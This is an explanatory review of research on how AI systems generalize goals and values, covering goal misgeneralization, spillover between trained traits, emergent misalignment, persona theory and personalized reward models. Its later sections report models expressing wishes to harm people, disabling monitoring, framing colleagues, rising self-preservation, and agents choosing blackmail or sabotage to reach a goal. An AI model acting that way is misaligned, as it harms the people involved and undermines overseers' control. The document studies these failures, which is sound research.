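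Elliott and colleagues saw such stages in a network trained on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and only later went straight for the cheese. The formula is only part of the explanation, though. It implies that enough training overcomes any share above zero, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training helped only slightly in the maze where they tested it.

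### Honesty as an ambiguous goal

The same ambiguity can affect values. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer is always right in training, "report what is true" and "report what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward on every example. The two goals lead to different reports when the code has an error too subtle for the engineer to find.

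Examples that separate the two goals can make the problem worse. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, repeating those mistakes earns more reward than telling the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that performs optimally under this feedback will then report the engineer's opinion. In the odds calculation, each mistake is like a level where the coin has been moved but the reward is still at the end.

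### Predicting which goal an agent learns

When the training data leave the goal open, the goal an agent learns depends on the network and its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured this dependence in small networks trained to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. The main analysis covered 108 agents with different training histories, and additional agents trained with distracting objects brought the total to 298. Brown and Young tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, one for each pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts.

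Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they largely did. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score, as in chess ratings, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the preferred object in 90 percent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. The preferences followed several regularities:

- Shape usually counted for more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the color of the maze walls, the weakest.
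- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favored blue objects and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals became stronger and blocked new ones. After training on a red object of another shape, training on red crosses mainly strengthened the preference for red, and crosses counted for much less than they would have otherwise.
- When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

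To predict preferences from training history, Brown and Young treat the value of an object as the sum of the values of its color and shape. Their model simulates how training would change these values. If g lists the features of the trained object and x those of another object, training on g raises the value of x by

(x·Mg) / (g·Mg)

times as much as it raises the value of g. M is a table, fitted to all the agents, of how strongly each feature affects every other. With the published values, training on a red cross raises the value of a blue cross by 63 percent as much as that of the red cross itself, and the value of a red ring by only 25 percent as much.

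The table compares this model with simpler ones. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, which include reaching neither object. The last column excludes those cases and near-ties.

| Prediction based on | Average error | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full training history | 0.151 | 79% |
| The same goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 79% |
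| The last goal only | 0.204 | 72% |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

The full model had almost the same error, 0.153, on training histories left out of the fit. No model that adds up feature values could get below 0.125 on these data, so this one is close to the limit for its type. History clearly matters, but the order of training made little difference overall.

These agents' goals look like a set of value weights, so their mistakes would be errors in the parameters. But Brown and Young chose color and shape as the features, and every object in the mazes was a combination of the two. The method would have predicted the behavior in CoinRun only if someone had thought to include the distance to the right-hand end as a feature. The evidence also comes from only one kind of network in simple mazes, with one training run for each history.

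### Selecting among ready-made policies

A language model could start reinforcement learning already knowing several complete ways of behaving. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built such models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. Alice answers correctly when the question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

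The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions with label A and fell from 40 percent to zero on those with label B, although the questions differed only in their labels. When the researchers trained it on label B instead, the model became Bob.

In a larger version with six labels and 20 characters, each character answered questions with three of the labels. After training on labels A, D and F, the model answered about 60 percent of questions with those labels correctly and refused all the others. A third version used years as labels. At first, the model refused most questions dated after 2024. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 moved the cutoff forward each time, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. The cutoff is a parameter, and training corrected it only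 up to the latest year in the examples. This was partly a result of the setup, because none of the characters answered questions from 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyze a simplified case in which training changes only how often each policy appears. Policies that earn less than the highest reward fade away. Among those tied for the highest reward, a policy that starts out more common increases its lead over the others. Suppose two policies always earn the reward and start with shares of 30 and 20 percent, while a third never earns it and starts with 50 percent. By the time the third has fallen to 1 percent, the ratio between the first two has grown from 1.5 to about 4.8. Bayesian updating would have kept it at 1.5. If a network trained on CoinRun worked like this, it would strengthen an initial leaning toward the right-hand end, even though the training levels provide no evidence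 either way.

The researchers taught the model these failures on purpose, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

### Do skill and goal each have a form and parameters?

The CoinRun agent's skill, including details such as when to jump, carried over to the new levels, but its goal did not. The parameters of the skill survived and the form of the goal was wrong, so the case does not fit a simple split in which the form survives and the parameters fail.

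One reply is that skill and goal each have their own form and parameters. The skill's form is which obstacles matter, and its parameters include how far to jump. The goal's form is which things are worth reaching, and its parameters are how much each is worth. This describes the examples well, since the CoinRun agent gets the form of its goal wrong and the flight-booking program gets the parameters wrong. But then the hypothesis that systems tend to get the form right holds for goals only if training includes enough situations in which the intended goal and alternative goals require different behavior. Developers can check this only for the alternatives they have thought of.

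The reply also assumes that one can separate an agent's skill from its goal. Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no clear effect on them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor moved through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and neither substitute was simply the agent's goal.

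The separation can be hard to see in language models too. When Gemma's accuracy on label B fell to zero, it could still answer the same questions with label A, but someone who saw only the label B result might conclude that it had lost the skill. Shah and colleagues' criterion for having the skill is whether a little tuning restores the performance.

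## When one value is trained into a language model, what happens to the others?

Developers often want to change a single trait of a language model, such as how readily it refuses dangerous requests. The training usually changes other traits too, a side effect researchers call spillover. The hierarchical account predicts some spillover because, if a model has learned how traits go together, evidence that an assistant is unusually honest is also evidence about how cautious or kind it is.

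### Two correlated traits

Suppose a learner has met many people and knows that honesty and caution each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. If both traits are measured in standard deviations from the average, a person whose honesty is h has an expected caution of 0.4h. Evidence that raises the learner's estimate of someone's honesty by one standard deviation therefore raises the estimate of their caution by 0.4 standard deviations. Weaker evidence that raises the honesty estimate by half as much raises the caution estimate by 0.2.

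A correlation is the same in both directions, so spillover between honesty and caution should be symmetric when both are measured in standard deviations. On other scales, the two effects can differ in size but not in sign. For example, if the correlation were 0.4 and honesty scores varied twice as widely as caution scores, one extra point of honesty would predict 0.2 extra points of caution, and one extra point of caution would predict 0.8 extra points of honesty.

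The correlation between honesty and caution is a population parameter, and a particular assistant's levels of each are local parameters. Training an assistant on one value should shift its other values by as much as the learned correlations imply.

### One value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, drew 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's chosen approach. The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on one value at a time, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate 5,000 answers that display the value. In direct preference optimization, it learns from 4,000 pairs of answers to favor the one that better fits the value. Only 49 values had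 enough data for the second method, so the main comparisons use models trained on those 49.

To measure the effects, Liu and colleagues wrote 11,188 scenarios that each set two values against each other. A language model judged how well each response served each value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If training on honesty raises the score for caution from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to 1, and the spillover is 0.5. If training halves the score from 0.6 to 0.3, the spillover is −0.5. Because the scenarios force a choice, the scores mostly measure priorities, so they are close to value weights.

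Training closed between 26 and 42 percent of the gap for the intended value, depending on the model and method. In one of the eight combinations, the intended value moved by 0.33 on average and the others by 0.18, up or down.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the spillover before training. One method compared written descriptions of the values, but methods that compared the network's internal activity worked better. One of these, for example, used persona vectors. To build a value's vector, they had the untrained model write answers for and against the value, then took the average difference in activity between the two sets. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions.

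The best activity-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured spillover, compared with 0.05 for the descriptions. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For bell-shaped data, a method with a correlation of 0.45 correctly identifies the larger of two spillover effects about 65 percent of the time. At 0.05, the figure is 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

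This moderately supports the hierarchical account. The activity came from each model before any training on the values, so spillover partly follows associations the model already had. These associations are between ways of behaving, and the wording of a value reveals little about them. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The same study contains indirect evidence about whether spillover effects are symmetric. Liu and colleagues compared each table of effects with a symmetrized version of itself to find the best score any symmetric predictor could reach, which averaged 0.89. If they symmetrized by averaging the two directions, as is usual, even a table with no symmetry would score about 0.71, because each effect makes up half of its own average. On that assumption, 0.89 implies a correlation of roughly 2 × 0.89² − 1 = 0.58 between the effect of training A on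 B and the effect of training B on A.

The models also resembled one another. Across models, the similarities between persona vectors correlated at 0.84 on average, and the measured spillover correlated at 0.76. For spillover, the training method mattered more than the model. Spillover correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained by the same method, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between the two methods, even on the same model.

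Models that learned from similar text may well have learned similar correlations between traits. But the models in each comparison also shared their value-training data, and answers chosen to show one value can also show others. If the honest answers in a dataset are also blunt, every model that imitates them will become blunter. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show whether it came from the earlier text or the value-training data.

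### Four ways to change a trait

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, varied the method more widely. They chose 24 traits, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and caring about the user, and tried to raise each one in up to four ways:

- a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to show the trait
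- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. A language model scored all the answers. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log odds and divided them by each trait's standard deviation across answers.

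When a method raised its target trait, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as much (median ratio 0.27). In the two-trait model, this would correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.27 between traits. The table shows how well various methods predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The last column converts each correlation as before.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation | Chance of ordering two effects correctly |
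|---|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 | 64% |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 | 56% |

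The last row shows the symmetry test, which supervised fine-tuning nearly fails. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, as the human correlation would suggest, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Similarly, training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12.

Symmetry held much better in reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the model then learns from its own answers. If its more power-seeking answers also tend to be more narcissistic, rewarding either trait will raise the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by others, here mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those examples of spite may be full of harmful advice, while the examples of harmful advice contain no spite. Training on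 spite would then increase harmful advice more than training on harmful advice would increase spite.

It also has to account for Liu and colleagues' results, which were fairly symmetric even in supervised runs. Their lowest score for any model and method was 0.86, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between opposite directions. They used a hundred times as many examples per value and measured forced choices between values, and either difference could matter.

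### Drift

The third row of the table suggests another source of asymmetry. Hunter and colleagues predicted how training on trait A would change trait B by averaging the changes in B when they trained the same model on everything else. This forecast uses no information about A, yet it was as accurate as one made by putting A in a system prompt. Much of the spillover is therefore drift, a change that happens whichever trait is trained.

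Drift can hide a symmetric link between two traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised claims of being sentient by 0.72 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. Suppose these traits also had a true link of 0.4 in both directions, and training raised the trained trait by 1 each time. Training on sentience claims would change caring by 0.4 − 0.99 = −0.59, while training on caring would change sentience claims by 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12. The effects would have opposite signs despite the symmetric link. The symmetry test did not subtract drift, so its low score is weaker evidence against learned correlations than it seems.

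Drift is itself a problem for the hierarchical account, because an ideal learner wouldn't change its view of a trait without evidence. Hunter and colleagues also trained each model on data meant to display no particular trait. The traits still moved, about half as much as in typical spillover. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift mostly moved traits toward their levels in the base version, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that made the model an assistant.

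Some of this could still be inference from faint clues. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on ordinary answers from three other models. In two cases, its traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. In the third, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. Data that seem neutral to a person may therefore carry information about the traits of the model that wrote them.

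Spillover can be harmful even when the aim of the training is harmless. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84. It also made them less agreeable and less caring toward users, which is the opposite of what human psychology predicts, because cooperative people tend to be kinder. Training models to claim sentience raised their self-preservation by 1.10.

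### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of spillover, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2025 to write code with security vulnerabilities. The models then misbehaved on unrelated topics, for example by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

Training on other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, has the same effect. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced the effect by training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art. The average of four misconduct measures (false answers, harmful replies to open questions, attempts to disable monitoring and attempts to frame a colleague) rose from 0.03 to 0.49.

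*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such results as inference about character. A language model first learns to predict text by many kinds of author and character. Later training provides evidence about one character, the Assistant. The version on the forum LessWrong describes this in Bayesian terms, with each training example raising the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowering the probability of those who wouldn't. Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob worked similarly, except that the researchers had built in the characters.

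The following example uses invented numbers for the prior shares and for how often each kind of programmer adds a security flaw nobody asked for.

| Character | Prior | Chance of a flaw per answer | After 1 flawed answer | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 28% | under 0.1% | about 0% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 56% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 16% | 63% | 99.9% |

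Training a model on code that a malicious character would write can also make it lie and threaten people, because such a character would do those things too. As with the marbles, the model has already learned how traits vary across characters, and the new examples are evidence of which character it is playing.

### Does the model infer a character?

The strongest evidence for this account comes from changing what the training examples imply. If the prompts ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer produces broad misalignment. A helpful assistant would write insecure code when asked, so doing so isn't evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In another experiment, a model that learned archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that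 the United States has 38 states.

Studies of internal activity support the same conclusion. One found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. The model therefore seems to reuse something it learned from stories and other text.

A reader commenting on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if models trained on it had stayed friendly, one could have said they had correctly inferred a careless programmer. Someone replied that the examples look too blatant to be careless mistakes, and that a friendly model would not have supported the theory. The first commenter granted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

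The dispute depends on how much more often malicious programmers add flaws than careless ones do. In the table, careless programmers start out nine times as common as malicious ones, but each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 2.5, so after three flawed answers malice is more likely than carelessness. If both groups added flaws equally often, the odds would stay at nine to one however many examples the model saw. Nobody measured these rates in advance, so the theory explains the result but did not predict it.

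Hunter and colleagues' forecasts come closer to a fair test, because Claude Opus 5.5 made them without seeing the results. Telling it to reason from the persona theory did not make its forecasts clearly better than giving it no theory. The study concludes that the theory is "directionally correct" but doesn't explain why the effects depend so much on the training method. A defender of the theory could reply that different methods supply different evidence about the character, but that reply makes the theory harder to test.

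Tagade and colleagues doubt that the misaligned models settle on one bad character. After the narrow training, they asked models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models stopped naming their developer reliably and gave many different kinds of answer. In nearly every case, the models' ability to tell their own summaries from another model's also fell to about chance. These results alone don't refute the theory, which allows for a spread of possible characters. Another experiment is harder for the theory to explain. The researchers trained models to pick out their own summaries, but chose at random which answers to mark correct. Random labels are no evidence of malice, yet this training worsened the misalignment from the narrow datasets. That result fits better with training damaging the model's existing character than with the model inferring a new one.

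Some evidence suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person flips a coin to choose between a pleasant task and a harmful one. When asked to continue the person's message, the model assigned a probability of 88 percent to "heads", which led to the pleasant task, and 1 percent to "tails". Before its training as an assistant, the same network usually assigned each outcome a probability near 50 percent. A neutral simulator would not favor an outcome because one of its characters prefers it. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, and they leave open how complete their theory is.

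Even when training selects a good character, the model may not stick to it reliably. *The Assistant Axis* reports that training moves models toward one region of the space of characters but only loosely ties them to it. Similarly, in the driving dilemmas, telling GPT-4o to answer as a progressive or a conservative changed its priorities far more than real people's priorities differ by politics.

### Cases, reasons and stories

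If spillover can spread bad behavior from a narrow dataset, it might also spread good behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of data. The amounts are given here in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads.

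| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an assistant declining an opportunity much like those in the test, and training on these examples helped only a little. Adding the reasons for declining helped far more. The most efficient data were conversations in which the assistant faced no temptation but advised a user who did. They matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of alignment tests, whereas training on test-like scenarios mainly improved scores on the test.

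The advice had to be of high quality. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without this step the rate was 19 percent.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. A possible explanation comes from a scenario about sabotaging research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. In hierarchical terms, earlier training had set the local parameters for the character Claude. When the model did not recognize the character as Claude, it relied on the population parameters, which is what it had learned about AIs in general, partly from science fiction. The stories would then have worked by changing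 the population parameters.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of conversation and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. But Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so the disagreement is hard for outsiders to resolve.

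Better training has not removed the problem from current systems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Do principles teach form?

An example of good behavior, like the coin at the end of every level, is compatible with many rules. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer might have learned never to coerce anyone, or only to leave emails about affairs alone. An explanation that the threat would use private information to coerce someone identifies the considerations that matter, so a model that had been missing them would learn the form from the explanation.

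But the model may already have had them. In a typical response before the training on advice, it noted that using the engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then decided that the stakes justified it. After the training, it called the same act manipulative and accepted being shut down. Both responses mention coercion and the model's assigned goal, but a different one prevails in each. Taken at face value, the responses suggest that the training corrected how much weight the model gave one value relative to the other. This evidence is limited because a model's written reasons may not be what determines its choice.

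We can't tell the two explanations apart from the overall rate of misconduct, since either a new consideration or a heavier weight on an old one would lower it. A more informative test would change one detail of the scenario at a time, such as whether the information is private or whether management approved the shutdown, and compare the model's choices before and after training. If its choices depended on privacy only after training, the model learned form from the principles. If they already depended on privacy, but too weakly to outweigh the goal, the principles changed a parameter.

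## Can a few examples from the new setting correct the parameters?

If a system already has the right form, a few examples from a new setting should be enough to correct its parameters. Researchers have tested this mostly by treating each person as a new setting with its own value weights.

### Fitting a few weights to each person

A reward model is a network trained to score answers as people would. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the network to score that one higher. They then train a language model to write answers that score well. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, it scores the first higher, and nearly half of users get the answer they like less.

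A factored reward model gives person i's score for an answer y to a prompt x as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢₖφₖ(x, y).

A network learns the features φ from many people's choices, and the λs are one person's value weights. The logistic formula used for the driving dilemmas gives the probability that person i prefers answer A to answer B, where U is now the difference between the two scores, rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B).

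Suppose answer A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for formality, while answer B scores 0 and 1. Someone who weights brevity at 1 and formality at 0.5 has an 82 percent chance of preferring A. Someone who weights them at −0.5 and 1 has a 12 percent chance. For a new person, developers keep the features and fit only the weights, as in last-layer retraining.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) first tried this on 84 users simulated by language models. Each user had two preferences, such as for short or formal answers. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the factored model scored 10 to 15 percent higher than a single shared reward model on a standard measure of how well it picked out the preferred answer. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match the factored model. Fifteen questions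 chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights worked better than 40 random ones.

In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people wrote descriptions of how they wanted a chatbot to answer them. With a language model as judge, answers that followed these descriptions beat generic ones 62 percent of the time. The factored model's answers beat generic ones 77 percent of the time after five comparisons and 80 percent after ten.

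The test with real people was smaller. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons, then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's usual answer and a personalized version. They preferred the personalized version 67 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The features came entirely from the simulated users, so the result shows that they carried over to people at least partly. But preferences about length and formality are far simpler than a conflict between privacy and safety.

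Good predictions also don't prove that the network found the considerations people use, because the data determine only the combined score. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to match.

### The features have to capture how people differ

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested a nearly identical model on a harder set of simulated users. Each user liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features from the users' choices. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70 percent of that user's other preferences correctly.

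Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten comparisons did not help. The ordinary model had been trained without information about which comparisons came from the same rater. It probably had features for what raters like on average but not for how they differ, so no choice of last-layer weights could fit a particular person well.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when they saw the ten comparisons in a prompt. But few real people choose answers by counting adverbs, so their knowledge of human preferences was of little use. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced users with existing reward models trained on real people's choices. With 50 comparisons, their model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases.

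They also worked out how the number of raters limits what a reward model can learn. Their bound on the gap between a model's error in training and its error on the whole population depends mainly on

(B + W/n) / m,

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. B is how much the model's average error varies between people, and W is how much its error varies from one comparison to another for the same person. Suppose B is 1 and W is 4. With 1,000 comparisons from ten raters, the quantity is 0.104, and unlimited comparisons from the same ten would lower it only to 0.1. With 1,000 comparisons from 100 raters, it is 0.014.

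The bound is lowest with one comparison per rater, but that isn't a reason for developers to collect only one, because a single answer from each person reveals very little about which preferences go together.

### Learning to use the evidence

Examples from the new setting can correct a model's parameters only if the model uses them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often don't. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and was then told which one the user had chosen. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the 624 simulated users weighted these features differently.

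An exact Bayesian learner recommended the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, stayed at 37 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The best of eight models reached 58 percent after five rounds, and human participants reached 47 percent. Every prompt listed the four features, so the models had the relevant variables. They failed to work out how much weight each feature carried, even though the choices contained enough information to do so.

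Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian learner, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. For comparison, they trained other copies on the right answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy after five rounds.

| Task | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
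| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The models were trained only on flights. The hotels had different features, such as distance from downtown, and the shopping task used descriptions of real products. The models therefore learned a way of inferring weights from choices that also worked for other features. The Bayesian guesses were probably better training data because they depended only on evidence the model could see. Nobody could know a user's favorite flight in the first round, so a model trained to name it then had no evidence to learn from.

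With 500 real people as users, the original models did well from the start, since most people want cheaper flights, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than those trained on right answers, but they beat the original models only in some model families.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of the same models. Gemma's recommendations matched those of the exact Bayesian learner 84 percent of the time after training on Bayesian guesses and 69 percent after training on right answers. The version trained on right answers encoded more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. Replacing its beliefs with those of the version trained on Bayesian guesses closed only part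 of the gap, so knowing someone's weights and acting on them are partly separate abilities. The models are small, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger ones, or models that reason at length, would benefit as much.

### Which cases count as similar

How much a system learns from one example depends on which other cases it treats as similar. Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner scores this −10. A simple learner that starts from zero and rates stealing money as 0.8 similar will predict −8 for stealing money. If it rates the similarity at 0.1, it will predict −1 and may have to steal money to find out how bad that is.

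*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) studied this effect in simple learning programs. People rated the morality of 50 actions from 0 to 100. A program then made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and learned the rating of each one it chose. Afterward, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback. One version used people's judgments of how similar the actions were, while another compared only the lengths of their descriptions. In the table, a bad action is one that people rated below 50.

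| Similarity based on | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgments | 80 | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44 | 594 | 52 | 438 |

Wynn and colleagues also collected similarity judgments from 20 language models. The closer these were to people's judgments, the better the program did on new actions, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation was weaker during learning, at 0.36, when programs with more human-like similarity judgments took slightly more bad actions, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to actions rated just below 50. Chatbots that made the choices themselves took almost no bad actions, so the experiment is better evidence about how similarity affects learning than about today's assistants.

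### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Fitting weights to a new person also assumes that the features still work on new answers, but training can undermine this assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that people compare answers from one distribution, and training on the resulting rewards makes the language model produce answers from another. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, for instance, the reward model might keep rewarding extra length in answers far longer than any they saw.

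LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both accuracy and calibration in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They gave a small reward model pairs of summaries in English, then the same pairs translated into French, Spanish and German. Translation lowered its accuracy from 72 to 66 percent and raised its expected calibration error from 0.15 to 0.20. When they instead replaced, added or deleted random words, the model was overconfident on lightly altered summaries, which still looked fairly normal, but its confidence on heavily altered ones fell to match its accuracy.

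Later reward models have similar weaknesses. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small changes that preserved the meaning or ranking of answers sometimes reduced leading reward models' accuracy to well below chance. The way a model computes its score affects which changes cause errors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares models that add a scoring layer to a network's features with models that derive the score from the probability of each word in the answer. Those with a scoring layer were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but the others did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both.

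Some calibration errors look like wrong parameters. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines reward models that estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. These models overestimated this probability, especially for hard problems and weaker language models. Further training for calibration removed most of the bias, even on other datasets.

Other errors are harder to correct. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) finds that one reward model's scores for right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems overlapped substantially, and some right answers scored below wrong answers to the same question. As with temperature scaling, rescaling the scores wouldn't correct their order. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), the link between higher scores and better answers weakened above about 0.8 on a scale from 0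 to 1, so pushing for the highest scores brought less real improvement.

A reward can stay well calibrated during training, at least where answers are easy to check. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward over 100 training steps as a small language model's answers changed. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy.

### What more comparisons can't recover

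More data won't help if the reward model leaves out a variable that affects people's choices. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with options numbered from 0 to 1. Up to some point, option a is worth a to everyone. Beyond that point, it is worth 2a or nothing with equal probability, depending on the omitted variable. The average value is still a, so option 1 is best on average.

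For example, let a be how technical an explanation is, and suppose that only experts can follow explanations at 0.8 or above. Half of the raters are experts. Each rater compares random pairs and picks the explanation worth more to them, or picks at random if neither is worth anything. An explanation below 0.8 then wins a fraction of its comparisons equal to a + 0.1, and one at 0.8 or above wins 0.5a + 0.05.

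| Explanation | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 55% |

Hadfield-Menell explains that ordinary preference learning ranks options by this share, known as the Borda count. It therefore ranks the explanation at 0.79 first and treats those at 0.40 and 0.90 as equally good. A million more comparisons would measure the shares more precisely without changing their order. With these data alone, a developer can't maximize average value or give each reader the right explanation. Maximizing average value isn't the only reasonable goal, since half the raters get nothing from the most technical explanation.

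A factored model might solve this case, because it uses information about which comparisons came from the same rater and could learn that some raters like technical explanations. That wouldn't help if the missing variable, such as whether the rater was in a hurry, changed from one occasion to the next.

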